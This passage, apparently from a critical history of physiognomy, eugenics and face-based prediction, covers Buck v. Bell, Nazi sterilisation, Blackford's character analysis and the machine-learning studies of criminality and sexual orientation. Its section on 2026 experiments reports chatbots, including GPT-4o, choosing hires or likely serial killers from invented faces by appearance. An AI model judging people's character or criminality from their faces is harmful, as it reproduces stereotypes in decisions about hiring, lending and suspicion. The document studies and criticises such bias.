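The colony's doctors gave Buck a mental age of nine and her mother Emma, also an inmate, slightly less than eight. The colony needed a third generation to show that the defect was hereditary, and it used Buck's baby, Vivian, who was less than eight months old. A social worker testified that Vivian had a look that was "not quite normal", but could not say what it was. Arthur Estabrook, a fieldworker from the Eugenics Record Office, gave Vivian a brief test and declared her below average. Laughlin supplied a written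 opinion on the family without meeting any of them, relying on information from the colony's superintendent.

In May 1927 the Supreme Court upheld the law eight to one. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes compared sterilisation to compulsory vaccination and wrote that "three generations of imbeciles are enough". Even by the colony's own figures, Carrie Buck was a "moron" on Goddard's scale, one grade above "imbecile". A surgeon sterilised her that October.

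The historian Paul Lombardo later found that almost every part of the case was wrong. Buck had done normally at school until her foster parents took her out to do housework. She said that she became pregnant when their nephew raped her. The family had her committed soon afterwards. Her lawyer, Irving Whitehead, had served on the colony's board and supported sterilisation, and he called no witnesses for her. Vivian was an ordinary pupil who once made the honour roll, and she died of an intestinal illness at eight. The Eugenics Archive holds a teacher's grade book that includes her.

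These discoveries show that the court was wrong about one family, but they also matter because the case depended on a three-person pedigree in which each label made the next easier to believe. Emma's record counted against Carrie, both women's records affected how people saw Vivian, and the judgment of Vivian was then used as evidence that Carrie's condition was hereditary. The social worker admitted under questioning that her knowledge of the mother might have influenced her view of the baby.

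American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws, including about 20,000 in California and about 8,000 in Virginia. Most of the operations took place after *Buck v. Bell*, and some states continued into the 1970s.

### The German law of 1933

Germany's Law for the Prevention of Hereditarily Diseased Offspring, of 14 July 1933, allowed compulsory sterilisation for nine conditions: congenital feeble-mindedness, schizophrenia, manic depression, epilepsy, Huntington's disease, hereditary blindness, hereditary deafness, severe deformity and severe alcoholism. Doctors had to report patients who might qualify. A hereditary health court of one judge and two doctors then decided whether to order sterilisation, and the police could bring people in by force.

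In 1934, the first year of operation, the courts ordered more than 56,000 sterilisations, more than all American states combined since 1907. About half of the cases were for feeble-mindedness, the least well defined of the nine conditions. Examiners used a questionnaire with general-knowledge questions about figures such as Bismarck and Columbus, which penalised people with little schooling. When country people with useful jobs failed it, courts could also consider how a person managed in everyday life. This allowed for more sensible decisions, but it also meant that courts could order the sterilisation of someone who had passed the test because of their conduct.

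By 1945 German authorities had sterilised about 400,000 people, and several thousand, most of them women, had died from the operation. Andrews and colleagues, who put the total at over 400,000, present Laughlin's law as the precedent, and there is good evidence for a connection. The journal *Eugenical News*, which Laughlin helped to edit, observed in 1933 that the German law read almost like the American model, and Heidelberg University gave him an honorary degree in 1936. But German eugenicists had been arguing for sterilisation since before the First World War, and Prussian officials had drafted a voluntary law in 1932. They did not need Laughlin to give them the idea, though they could cite America to show that the policy was respectable.

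The sterilisation law was also separate from the racial laws of 1935, which banned marriages between Jews and other Germans. Anthropologists did examine faces under those laws when a person's paternity was in doubt, comparing noses, ears and other features to judge whether the father had been Jewish. The result could decide whether the person lived. The anthropologists were inferring ancestry rather than character, although the regime treated ancestry as proof of character.

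### Pearson and Moul's Jewish schoolchildren

Eugenicists also used measurement to argue about immigration. Laughlin told a congressional committee in 1922 that southern and eastern European immigrants were over-represented in American asylums, prisons and poorhouses. Few immigrants were children, who seldom enter such institutions, and his comparison did not properly adjust for this difference in age. Congress sharply restricted immigration from those regions in 1924, and Laughlin's figures were one of several reasons.

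Karl Pearson and Margaret Moul studied the same question in Britain with far more elaborate methods. Their study, *The Problem of Alien Immigration into Great Britain* (1925), opened the first issue of Pearson's new journal, *Annals of Eugenics*. Before the First World War, investigators had examined more than 1,000 children of Russian and Polish Jews at the Jews' Free School in east London. They recorded the children's physique, eyesight, illnesses and cleanliness, their parents' earnings, the state of their homes, and teachers' ratings of their intelligence. Pearson and Moul wrote that they had no political, religious or social prejudices and that they rejoiced in numbers and figures "for their own sake". They concluded that the immigrants were on average "somewhat inferior physically and mentally" to the native population, and argued for restricting immigration.

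The data gave weak support for the claim about intelligence. The Jewish girls had lower ratings than the English girls in the comparison, but the Jewish boys did about as well as the English boys. Pearson and Moul responded by raising the standard. They wrote that the Jewish boys were not markedly superior to native children, and that only marked superiority would justify admitting immigrants. That condition was a policy judgment that no measurement could have supplied. A reader who thought that immigrants should be healthy and about as able as everybody else could have used the boys' figures to argue for admitting them.

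The ratings were not strictly comparable, because different teachers had rated the Jewish and English children, and a teacher who calls a child "slow" is usually comparing the child with the rest of the class. A school full of bright pupils could therefore have the same average rating as a school of dull ones.

Pearson and Moul also wanted to show that intelligence was inborn. They found only weak correlations between the children's intelligence and their home conditions, and inferred that environment mattered little. But nearly all the children had immigrant parents and came from the same part of London. Like Goring's comparisons of convicts with each other, correlations within the school could not measure the effect of anything the children shared, such as having parents who were new to the country.

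In 2013 the statisticians Darcie Delzell and Cathy Poliak re-examined the study and judged many of its inferences careless and far-fetched. They thought Pearson's eugenics and nationalism might have influenced him. Pearson had been more careful in earlier work. He had warned in 1899 about pooling groups that differ, and in 1903 he had refused to predict anyone's ability from the size of their head. The study probably changed little, since Parliament had already restricted immigration in 1905 and 1919.

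### Katherine Blackford's analysis of applicants

While governments used pedigrees and tests, some American employers returned to judging people by their faces. Katherine Blackford, a physician, sold a system for judging job applicants by their appearance. *The Rise and Fall of Katherine Blackford's Character Analysis* (Zickar, 2024) dates the system's popularity in business to roughly 1914 to 1925.

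Blackford and her husband, Arthur Newcomb, explained how to run an employment department in *The Job, the Man, the Boss*, first published in 1914. While the applicant filled in a form, the interviewer quietly filled in another, noting hair, eyes, texture, the shape of the head and hands, the mouth and the chin. The interviewer wrote in cipher so that the applicant could not read it. The system used nine "fundamental physical variables", of which colour and profile were the best known. People with a convex profile, meaning a prominent nose and a receding forehead and chin, were supposedly quick and impatient, while those with a concave profile were supposedly slow and patient.

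Blackford and Newcomb told interviewers to be polite about letters of recommendation but take little notice of them. They argued, reasonably, that employers often praise a bad worker to get rid of him. They said the finest collection of letters they had ever seen belonged to an old printer whom every reputable printing house in the Middle West had dismissed. They then claimed that external signs were "infallibly dependable", which does not follow from references being unreliable.

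They based the theory behind the signs on evolution, arguing that body and mind had evolved together, so every bodily feature had to correspond to something in the mind. Blackford (1916) applied this to colouring in *Blondes and Brunets*. She argued that fair people had evolved in the cold and gloom of north-western Europe, where only the vigorous, clever and aggressive survived, while dark people had evolved in warm places where life was easy. Her "law of color" claimed that the differences between white and black people also existed, in proportion, between blonds and brunets of the same race. She described the normal blond as "always and everywhere" positive, dynamic, domineering, hopeful and changeable, and the normal brunet as negative, imitative, submissive, cautious and plodding.

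Even if the story about climate were true, it would give no reason to expect a fair man to be bolder than his dark-haired brother, since both have the same ancestors. Blackford quoted Havelock Ellis, the British writer on criminals, as support. Yet in one of the passages she reprinted, Ellis says that a fair man tends to be bold because he comes from a bold stock and "not because he is fair". In Ellis's version, ancestry is a confounder that affects both colouring and temperament, so colour is a poor guide to temperament wherever the stocks have mixed.

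Blackford also had an answer for every exception. She claimed that Inuit and Native Americans were dark and energetic because they had evolved in cold, bright places, and that gloomy, timid blonds had suffered from too much sunlight. She wrote that brunets excel at sports needing endurance, and in the next sentence that most athletes are blonds even in such sports. The preface called colour an "infallible indication" of character but warned readers not to conclude that a particular blond man was inconstant, because other signs might modify the verdict. Like Lombroso's subtypes, these qualifications left few observations that could count against the theory.

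She insisted that neither colour was better. Her chart credited brunets with attractive traits such as patience, constancy and affection. But the book also said that brunets willingly let blonds govern them, and that some Latin American republics seemed to need a white protectorate. An employer who followed the chart would put fair men in charge and give dark men the detailed work.

*The Job, the Man, the Boss* contains the outline of a proper test. Each worker's analysis went into a folder with the record of his later performance on the back, which Blackford and Newcomb called an effective check on the analyses. An effective check would have required comparing analyses with performance across many workers. Even then, the department had no records for people it had turned away, so it could not find out whether they would have done well. It also placed the folder in front of whoever dealt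 with the worker later, so the first analysis could influence how they treated him.

Supervisors' reports were also a poor standard. One foreman reported on 104 men and credited 99 of them with every good quality on the list. Within a week he recommended dismissing one of the 99 and ticked every bad quality for him.

### Testing the system

Industrial psychologists had scientific reasons to challenge Blackford, and commercial ones too, since they were selling tests to the same employers. Henry Link attacked her kind of theory in *Employment psychology* (1919). Character analysts argued that fine skin meant a fine mind because the brain begins in the embryo as an ingrowth of the skin. Link accepted the embryology but replied that a common origin did not mean the two stayed connected in the adult. He added that nobody had established a relation between traits such as initiative and hair colour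 or eye position.

Donald Paterson and Katherine Ludgate tested the law of colour in *Blond and Brunette Traits* (1922). They asked each of 94 people to choose the two most pronounced blonds and the two most pronounced brunets they knew, and to say which of Blackford's traits each one had. This produced ratings of 187 blonds and 187 brunets. The judges attributed the supposedly blond traits to brunets about as often as to blonds, and they divided the supposedly brunet traits just as evenly.

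The raters could see their friends' hair, so any who believed that blonds were fiery or fickle might have exaggerated the differences. That makes the lack of a difference more convincing. But friends' opinions are inexact, and with 187 people in each group, a gap of up to about ten percentage points could easily be due to chance. The study therefore rules out a difference that holds always and everywhere, but not a slight tendency. A tendency too small for this method to find would be no use to an employer choosing between two applicants.

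Glen Cleeton and Frederick Knight examined a wider range of signs in *Validity of Character Judgments Based on External Criteria* (1924). They had close associates rate about 30 fraternity and sorority members on eight traits, including sound judgement, will power, leadership and originality. They then measured the features of the head and face that character analysts associated with each trait, and correlated the measurements with the ratings. Some correlations were positive and others negative, and their average was close to zero.

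With so few students, a single coefficient could reach 0.36 by chance about one time in 20, so Cleeton and Knight could not rule out a weak relation for any one feature. Their evidence comes from the whole set of coefficients. If the analysts' rules had been generally sound, most coefficients should have been in the predicted direction, even if each was unreliable. Cleeton and Knight also avoided one of Gall's errors by taking the rules from the analysts beforehand instead of looking for whichever bump fit.

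They also had strangers judge the same students by appearance. The strangers agreed with one another fairly well, but their ratings were only weakly related to those of the students' friends. Such agreement can mislead an employer, since three interviewers who all distrust a man's face may simply share a prejudice. The sociologist Stuart Rice made this point in *Stereotypes* (1926), which described common images of what a type of person looks like as a source of error in judging character.

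Judgments from photographs were no better. *Applications of Psychology* (Moss, 1929) reports an experiment in which Donald Laird and Herman Remmers asked nearly 400 people to rank ten college students by intelligence from their pictures. Laird concluded that the judges would have done as well with their eyes closed. The judges' age, sex, intelligence and education made no difference. Ten faces are too few to rule out a weak relation between appearance and intelligence, however many people judge them, but the result gave no support to employers who relied on photographs.

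The psychologists' own tests could do better when they measured something close to the job. Moss reports on a test of mechanical knowledge that asked apprentices about tools and how to use them. Of those who scored above 240 points, 80 per cent later ranked above average in efficiency, compared with 25 per cent of the rest. The questions had a plausible connection with the work, and an employer could see how often the test failed.

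By this standard, Blackford's signs deserved to be tested like any others. *Procedures in employment psychology*, a manual by Walter Bingham and Max Freyd, said that investigators might, "if disposed", try items from her system alongside height, strength and medical history. Zickar concludes that the psychologists succeeded in discrediting her, though she influenced their methods and taught them to market themselves. Employers remained interested in applicants' faces, and Moss observed in 1929 that they almost universally required a photograph.

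## Criminality predicted from photographs, 2016 to 2026

In November 2016 two engineers, Xiaolin Wu of McMaster University and Xi Zhang of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, reported in *Automated Inference on Criminality using Face Images* that a neural network could tell photographs of criminals from photographs of other men with 89.51 per cent accuracy (Wu and Zhang, 2016). The task was similar to one from the 1920s, when psychologists tested whether people could judge intelligence from ten photographs, but it used far more faces. Wu and Zhang wrote that they had expected modern methods to refute physiognomy, but that their results had not done so.

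### Four classifiers and 1,856 faces

All 1,856 photographs showed Chinese men aged 18 to 55 without facial hair or scars. Wu and Zhang used an automated program to collect photographs of 1,126 "non-criminals" from the web. These men included waiters, truck drivers, doctors and professors, and about half had university degrees. Of the 730 "criminals", 330 were wanted suspects whose pictures the Chinese authorities had published. A city police department supplied photographs of the other 400 under a confidentiality agreement. Wu and Zhang list 235 violent and 536 non-violent offenders, a total of 771, and do not explain the extra 41.

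The researchers cropped each picture to the face and upper neck, removed the colour, evened out the brightness and shrank it to 80 by 80 pixels. Three of their classifiers used features such as the positions of the corners of the eyes and mouth. Logistic regression gives each feature a weight and adds up the weighted features. The nearest-neighbour method gives a face the most common label among the faces most like it. A support vector machine finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the groups.

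The fourth classifier, a convolutional neural network, worked directly from the pixels. It slides small filters, adjusted during training, across a picture to detect edges and textures, then combines these into larger patterns and finally a score. The network had the highest AUC, 0.954, meaning that it would rank a random "criminal" above a random "non-criminal" about 95 times in 100. Logistic regression had the lowest, 0.867.

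A large network can memorise its training pictures, so researchers test it on pictures they have held out. Wu and Zhang divided the photographs into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. The network was right 89.51 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for always answering "non-criminal", so some difference between the two sets of photographs carried over to pictures it had not been trained on. Because the held-out pictures came from the same websites and police files as the training pictures, the test could not establish what that difference was or whether the network would work on photographs from elsewhere.

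Wu and Zhang claimed that their method was free of human observers' biases because a classifier has no emotions, religion or political doctrine and never gets tired. But police and courts had decided which men counted as criminals, and a classifier trained to reproduce those decisions can reproduce any prejudice in them.

As a check, the researchers retrained the classifiers on randomly assigned labels, and accuracy fell to 48 per cent. They reasoned that a classifier that had memorised its pictures would have separated the random groups too. This is wrong, because memorising random labels does not help a classifier label new faces. The original held-out test was better evidence against memorisation, and Andrews and colleagues go too far in saying that nobody can control for memorisation with fewer than 2,000 images. The random labels also could not reveal a confounder, because shuffling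 breaks every link between label and picture, whether it comes from the bones of the face, the expression or the camera.

### Expression, clothing and class

In the essay *Physiognomy's New Clothes*, the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Margaret Mitchell and the psychologist Alexander Todorov placed this kind of work in the history of scientific racism and argued that the models were deeply flawed, according to Notre Dame's summary. Much of the criticism of Wu and Zhang concerned clothing and expression. Their paper printed three sample photographs each of criminals and non-criminals. Andrews and colleagues describe the criminals as dour-looking and dressed in black T-shirts, and the non-criminals as smiling and dressed in white collars and suit jackets.

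Andrews and colleagues write that all the photographs came from government-issued IDs and that the criminals were men who had been arrested. According to Wu and Zhang, only the criminals' pictures were government ID portraits, which they stress were not mugshots. Organisations such as estate agencies and law firms had taken most of the others for their websites. The paper's abstract calls the criminals convicted, but the group was less uniform than either description suggests, since 45 per cent were wanted suspects and the police usually look for a suspect before a trial.

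The biologist Carl Bergstrom and the information scientist Jevin West argued in Calling Bullshit's *Criminal machine learning* that the source of the photographs matters because people pose differently for ID portraits and company websites. Wu and Zhang had found that the criminals' upper lips were more curved than the non-criminals', the angle from the tip of the nose to the corners of the mouth was smaller, and the inner corners of the eyes were closer together. Bergstrom and West pointed out that smiling straightens the upper lip and spreads the corners of the mouth. The network might therefore have learned to detect the smiles of men photographed for company websites.

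A difference in camera distance might explain the narrower gap between the eyes, which a smile does not obviously explain. None of the three measurements separated the groups cleanly. If the nose-to-mouth angles followed a bell curve, the paper's averages and variances imply that a randomly chosen criminal would have a smaller angle than a randomly chosen non-criminal about 70% of the time.

Wu and Zhang also averaged the faces of each group, as Galton had done with his convicts, and found the criminal and non-criminal averages "hardly distinguishable". They concluded that criminals have no typical face but that their faces vary more than those of law-abiding people, and called this a law of normality. Bergstrom and West saw a frown in the criminal average and a smile in the other. The greater variety among the criminals could also have come from the photographs, since portraits that firms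 commission for their websites may resemble one another more than ID pictures from police forces across China.

Calling Bullshit raises a separate problem with the label. Studies, most of them American, suggest that juries convict unattractive defendants more readily. Even if the network had found a real difference in the men's features, it might have learned which faces make a conviction more likely rather than which men commit crimes.

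### Wu and Zhang's reply

In May 2017 Wu and Zhang answered their critics in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*. They said that the classifiers had seen only the men's faces, as Bergstrom and West had assumed, so white collars could not have affected the results. The network therefore did not use clothing, but the difference in collars still suggested a confounder, the men's social and economic status. Wu and Zhang apologised for not being able to control for it and speculated that accuracy would fall if they could. They had no table like the one for the invented firm, which separates yard workers from office workers.

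The researchers said they had controlled for obvious smiles and sadness but not for "faint micro-expressions". Their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smiles in the representative non-criminal faces, only a more relaxed look. The researchers suggested that culture might explain the disagreement. That is possible, but relaxation is also a passing state, so detecting it with a network is what Lichtenberg called pathognomy.

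They also conceded that treating a conviction as proof that a man was a criminal had been "a serious oversight". They still argued that experts could try to produce labels independent of the accused's appearance, and that machine learning could help to detect human prejudice as well as reinforce it. Detecting prejudice this way is possible in principle. If a model could predict from faces alone which of several equally strong cases ended in conviction, that would be evidence that the courts were prejudiced. But fair labels would not have removed the difference between photographs from police files and photographs from company websites.

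Wu and Zhang's account of their motive is harder to accept. They wrote that they had only wanted to know whether a machine could acquire people's first impressions, and had chosen criminality as an easy test case. That aim would call for training the model on impressions collected from people, but in the 2016 paper they trained it on police records and concluded that classifiers "are able to make reliable inference on criminality". The paper included one small experiment on impressions, in which 50 Chinese students looked at seven computer-made average faces and tended to find the criminal ones more criminal-looking.

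### What a positive result would mean

The reply also accused bloggers and journalists of the base rate fallacy, which is to read a classifier's accuracy as the chance that a flagged person belongs to the group. Suppose a classifier flags 90 per cent of criminals (its sensitivity), clears 90 per cent of everybody else (its specificity), and 1 per cent of men are criminals. Among 10,000 men:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
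|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Others | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| All men | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,080 flagged men, 90, or about 8 per cent, are criminals. Wu and Zhang used a sensitivity of 89 per cent, a specificity of 93 per cent and a crime rate of 0.36 per cent to calculate that a flagged man had a 4.39 per cent chance of breaking the law.

The arithmetic is right, but the 89 per cent seems to be the network's overall accuracy rather than its sensitivity. An overall accuracy of 89.51 per cent and a specificity of 93 per cent imply that the network correctly identified about 84 per cent of the criminals, which lowers the result only slightly, to 4.2 per cent. The crime rate affects the result much more, and the researchers did not say whether theirs counted offences or offenders, or over what period. If 1 per cent of men were criminals, their other figures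 would give 11 per cent.

Wu and Zhang hoped the calculation would reassure their critics, and they strongly opposed any practical use of the method. But by their own figures, a man the method flags is still 12 times as likely as the average man to break the law, and a police force might consider that reason enough to watch him. The calculation also depends on the method's reported accuracy, and the critics' main complaint was that this accuracy would not hold for photographs outside the original collection.

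### Mugshots against research photographs

Hashemi and Hall (2020) reported an even higher accuracy, 97 per cent, in the *Journal of Big Data*. They had trained a network on 5,000 mugshots from a US National Institute of Standards and Technology database and 5,000 faces from five other collections. The network did about as well when they repeated the work with men only.

Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020), in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, examined where Hashemi and Hall's pictures came from. Every mugshot was a printed photograph later digitised with the same model of camera, while the other pictures were taken of live people with a variety of cameras. The mugshots were also in a different file format and were originally greyscale, whereas Hashemi and Hall had converted the others from colour. A network could sort the pictures almost perfectly by any of these differences without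 using the face. Hashemi and Hall had acknowledged that the conditions differed, but thought this "might have slightly contributed" to the result.

The label was weaker than Wu and Zhang's, since American police take a mugshot at arrest, before anyone has established guilt. Bowyer and colleagues searched the database's documentation for the words "criminal", "convicted" and "guilty" and found none of them. They also noticed that the database's web page lists 3,248 images of 1,573 people, far fewer than the study reported using, and could not explain the discrepancy. If the study included several pictures of the same person, some people may have appeared in both the training and the test sets, which would have made the test easier.

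To show that a high accuracy score can mean little, Bowyer and colleagues took 1,721 of the mugshots and 1,721 pictures from the research collection Labeled Faces in the Wild. They trained a simple classifier, based on the direction of edges in the image, on 60 per cent of the pictures, and it labelled 95.86 per cent of the rest correctly. They then gave it 689 faces from a third collection. It classified 63 per cent as criminals, although the researchers assumed that almost none of the people pictured had ever been convicted of a crime.

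Bowyer and colleagues raise the same objection to the Chinese study, because every criminal's photograph came from a police source and every non-criminal's from the web, but here the evidence is more mixed. Wu and Zhang had tried to mask the traces of particular cameras by adding random noise to the pictures. At the heaviest setting, the network's accuracy fell to 76.88 per cent. Classifiers that used only the positions of points on the face started lower but lost less accuracy, staying between about 77 and 84 per cent. File formats and camera noise have little effect on where the corner of a mouth appears, so they probably cannot explain the whole result, though expression, head tilt and camera distance still could.

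A new set of photographs would have been a better test, and Wu and Zhang came close to running one. They took four casual pictures of each of ten male students and found that the classifiers' answers were consistent more than 83 per cent of the time, but they did not report how many of the students the classifiers labelled as criminals.

Bowyer and colleagues propose that journals reject any study in which the photographs for each label come from a different source. They suggest that researchers who still want to pursue the question compare identical twins of whom only one has a criminal record, or two similar-looking people cropped from the same group photograph. Either design would remove most differences in camera and setting. Twins also share their genes and usually their upbringing, so comparing them could miss a facial difference that came from either.

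They also argue that predicting criminality from faces is impossible in principle. They imagine five photographs of one man: before he has thought of committing a crime, after he has decided to, after he has done it, in prison, and after his release. A developer has to say which show a criminal face. If all five do, the man was born a criminal, as Lombroso believed of some offenders. If only the later ones do, then a decision, an act or a verdict must have changed his face.

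This is a strong argument against a mark of criminality, but a classifier could predict convictions without one. Courts convict young men far more often than old women, so a classifier that recognised only age and sex would do better than chance in a mixed crowd. Wu and Zhang included only men, but the only age control they described was a range of 18 to 55, so the criminals may have been older or younger on average than the other men. A weak association could exist even among men of the same age. Bowyer and colleagues themselves cite a 2018 Cornell University study that took all its photographs from the same source, in which participants identified the convicted at a rate that was low but above chance. An earlier Cornell study, which Wu and Zhang had cited in support, mixed mugshots of arrested people with pictures of students on campus.

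The journal retracted Hashemi and Hall's paper later in 2020 because they had not sought approval from their ethics committee for a study using human biometric data, according to the *Retraction Note*. Both researchers agreed to the retraction. The photographs were not the reason for it, so it does not settle whether the method worked. The same year, Harrisburg University announced software that could supposedly identify criminals from a picture with 80 per cent accuracy and "no racial bias". According to Bowyer and colleagues, the university removed the press release after an outcry, at the request of the faculty involved.

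### Chatbots and invented faces

More recent AI models will judge faces without being trained on police records. Lehr, Lothe and Banaji (2026), in *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, ran 13 experiments with nearly 8,000 trials on four chatbot models from 2024 and 2025. In most trials they showed a model two faces and asked which person was more competent, more trustworthy or better suited to some role.

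The people pictured were not real. Psychologists had collected ratings of many faces, worked out which shapes and textures made people look competent or trustworthy, and generated versions of the same face with more or less of each quality. The decisions were whom to hire as a university president, whose start-up to fund and whom to choose to manage a retirement portfolio. In the table below, "expected" answers are those that match the human impressions of the faces.

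| Model | Expected answers on competence | Expected answers on decisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 75% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 96% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89% | 89% |

Lehr and colleagues thought newer models might avoid a known human error by reasoning, but all three did worse than GPT-4o on the decisions. In 66 per cent of 150 trials, where guessing would give 50 per cent, GPT-4o also called a rhesus macaque more trustworthy if people had rated its face as nice.

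The researchers asked only GPT-4o the most serious questions, about which of two people was more likely to be a serial killer, to be arrested for human trafficking, or to defraud the public with a Ponzi scheme. In 540 trials it chose the less trustworthy-looking face 69 per cent of the time. It did so 91 per cent of the time when the faces differed most in apparent trustworthiness, and 53 per cent, no better than chance, when they differed least.

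Lehr and colleagues made GPT-4o choose between two faces, told it to rely on its instincts when uncertain, and left out questions that it had refused to answer in a pilot, so these results do not mean that it spontaneously accuses people of murder. A model with no tendency to favour either face could still have chosen at random, but GPT-4o did not.

They also estimate that people would give the expected answer on competence about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for GPT-4o. The comparison is rough because they derived the human figure from ratings of single faces. Part of the gap may exist because people disagree with one another, while one model asked repeatedly gives similar answers. An employer who replaced a varied group of interviewers with a single model could lose the benefit of that disagreement.

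The chatbots in these experiments only had to match people's ideas of what a trustworthy or competent person looks like, whereas Wu and Zhang's network had to match a police or court record and so could in principle have found a pattern that no human observer had noticed. A computer-generated man has no criminal record, so GPT-4o could not have been right or wrong about him, and even a score of 100 per cent would be no evidence that faces reveal character. Lehr and colleagues think the models most likely learned these impressions from human writing, though they cannot rule out that the training data contained labelled faces.

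Wu accepted this distinction in a later study. He trained a model on the words that young Chinese men associated with pictures of women, such as "sweet" or "pompous". He told the magazine Undark (*Facing Facts*, 2017) that the study concluded "NOTHING" about whether those perceptions were valid.

The distinction is less clear in practice, because impressions affect what happens to people. Todorov, writing for Chicago Booth, reports that borrowers who look trustworthy are more likely to get loans, and at lower interest rates. Impressions may affect how suspects are treated too. *Do Characteristics of Faces That Convey Trustworthiness and Dominance Underlie Perceptions* describes an experiment in which people rated police mugshots. For the male faces, ratings of how criminal a man looked had a correlation of −0.89 with ratings of how trustworthy he looked and 0.83 with ratings of how angry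 he looked. If police and judges share these impressions and act on them, a network trained on convictions will partly learn the same stereotype as the chatbots, and will seem accurate because the stereotype helped to produce the convictions.

A researcher could have people rate how trustworthy each face looks, then test whether the network can still tell convicted from unconvicted men with equal ratings. If its accuracy fell to chance, the network would be detecting only how trustworthy the men look.

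## Sexual orientation, politics and personality predicted from photographs, 2017 to 2026

Wu and Zhang compared men from police files with men from company websites, so their network may have learned differences between the photographs rather than between the men. In 2017, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University largely avoided this problem by taking pictures of gay and straight people from the same American dating website. Their labels were also better, because the people had described themselves as gay or straight. They reported that a computer model could tell the two groups apart more accurately than human judges. *The Economist* put the study on its cover that September, while the gay-rights organisations GLAAD and the Human Rights Campaign called it "junk science".

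### What 81 per cent means

In *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation* (2018), Wang and Kosinski used 35,326 photographs of white Americans. They started with VGGFace, a network that other researchers had trained to recognise celebrities. VGGFace converts a photograph into 4,096 numbers, which should be similar for any two pictures of the same person. They then trained a logistic regression to predict sexual orientation from these numbers and tested it on pictures outside the training set.

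With one photograph of each person, the model scored 81 per cent for men and 71 per cent for women. With five photographs, the scores rose to 91 and 83 per cent. Human judges scored 61 per cent for men and 54 per cent for women.

These percentages are AUCs, so the model gives a random gay man a higher score than a random straight man 81 times in 100. Picking gay men out of a crowd is harder, because most of the crowd is straight. *Author Note*, Kosinski and Wang's defence of the study, last updated in 2022, gives the example of 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, and a model with an AUC of 0.91. Of the 100 men with the highest scores, 47 were gay, whereas a random 100 would include about seven. Of the top ten, nine were gay.

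The model would do much worse with a single photograph. If scores for gay and straight people follow bell curves of equal width, then at an AUC of 0.81 about 30 of the top 100 men would be gay. Among 1,000 women with the same proportion of lesbians, at an AUC of 0.71, about 20 of the top 100 would be lesbians. Most of the people the model picked out would therefore be straight, although gay people would be three or four times as common among them as in the whole group.

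The model's 91 per cent is an AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen gay person above a randomly chosen straight one. Some critics objected that anyone could beat it by calling everybody straight, which would be right for 93 per cent of people. Kosinski and Wang accept the comparison, but the 93 per cent is the share of people labelled correctly, not an AUC. Calling everybody straight has an AUC of only 0.5, because it gives everyone the same score.

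### Hormones, make-up and glasses

In their 2017 draft, Wang and Kosinski also offered the prenatal hormone theory as an explanation. According to this theory, unusual exposure to male hormones in the womb influences both whom people are attracted to and the shape of their faces. They trained another model to tell male faces from female ones, and it rated gay men's faces as more feminine than straight men's, and lesbians' faces as more masculine than straight women's. They claimed "strong support" for the theory in the draft, which The Conversation quotes.

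Kosinski and Wang claimed less in the published article, calling the findings consistent with the theory. In the author note, they add that consistency does not prove the theory and that they did not design the study to explore the origins of sexual orientation. However, Andrews and colleagues quote them as writing that the findings "advance our understanding of the origins of sexual orientation".

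Kosinski and Wang now also use the theory to support the classifier, taking the discovery of feminine features in gay men, which the theory predicts, as evidence that the classifier is valid. But the theory, as they describe it, predicts unusual preferences as well as unusual faces, so it would fit a difference in jaws, beards or baseball caps. Straight men and lesbians did wear more baseball caps in the photographs. A purely cultural explanation would also fit the beards and the caps, which makes their argument less persuasive.

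In their January 2018 essay *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell looked for cultural explanations. They asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions about their appearance, habits and attractions. Straight women wore more eyeshadow than lesbians, and gay men and women wore glasses more often than straight people. Eyesight did not seem to explain the difference in glasses. Women under 40 attracted only to men reported poor vision about as often as other women, but more of them wore contact lenses.

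The survey also provided evidence on Wang and Kosinski's suggestion that low exposure to male hormones before birth might explain why gay men's average face had a fainter beard. Among men under 31, those attracted only to women were 75 per cent more likely to have a beard, goatee or moustache, but the difference disappeared among men in their forties. A cause that acts before birth would be unlikely to stop having an effect at 40, whereas fashions often differ between generations. Wang and Kosinski had also linked straight men's darker skin to testosterone, but straight men in the survey were 29 per cent more likely to work outdoors, which could also darken their skin.

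Agüera y Arcas and his co-authors then tried to guess which of two women was a lesbian from the survey answers alone. Using only the answer about eyeshadow, they were right 63 per cent of the time. With seven questions, about make-up, hair length, glasses and outdoor work, they were right 70 per cent of the time, almost the same as the 71 per cent that Wang and Kosinski's model achieved from a photograph. Habits could therefore account for the model's score for women, though this does not show that the model relied on them. The essay gives no such figure for men, whose orientation the model predicted more accurately.

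Kosinski and Wang replied that the outline of the face is hard to change by grooming, and that a classifier using only the outline had an AUC of 0.75 for men and 0.63 for women. But the camera angle can change the apparent outline. A picture taken from below makes the chin look larger and the nose shorter, and one taken from above does the opposite. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues noticed darker nostrils in the average faces of straight men and lesbians, and suggested that straight men tend to hold the camera low and straight women high. They inferred this from the average faces and did not measure the angle of each photograph.

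They had better evidence against the claim that VGGFace concentrates on fixed features. Tom White, a researcher in New Zealand, used its output to tell happy faces from neutral ones with 92 per cent accuracy and to pick out every face turned to the right in a set of 576 test images. The output therefore contains information about expression and pose, which a model of sexual orientation could use.

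### Leuner's replication

In *A Replication Study* (2018), John Leuner, a master's student at the University of Pretoria, repeated the study with 20,910 new photographs of 10,372 people aged 18 to 35 from three dating sites. The people came from many countries, and most were white or Asian. He rebuilt the model that used VGGFace and another that used only distances between points on the face, such as the corners of the eyes.

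He also added a test in which he trained a model on photographs shrunk to a five-by-five grid of coloured squares, which removed the shape of the eyes, nose and mouth. The table gives the AUC for one photograph per person.

| Method | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Human judges, Wang and Kosinski | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| VGGFace, Wang and Kosinski | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| VGGFace, Leuner | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Distances between points, Leuner | 0.62 | 0.72 |
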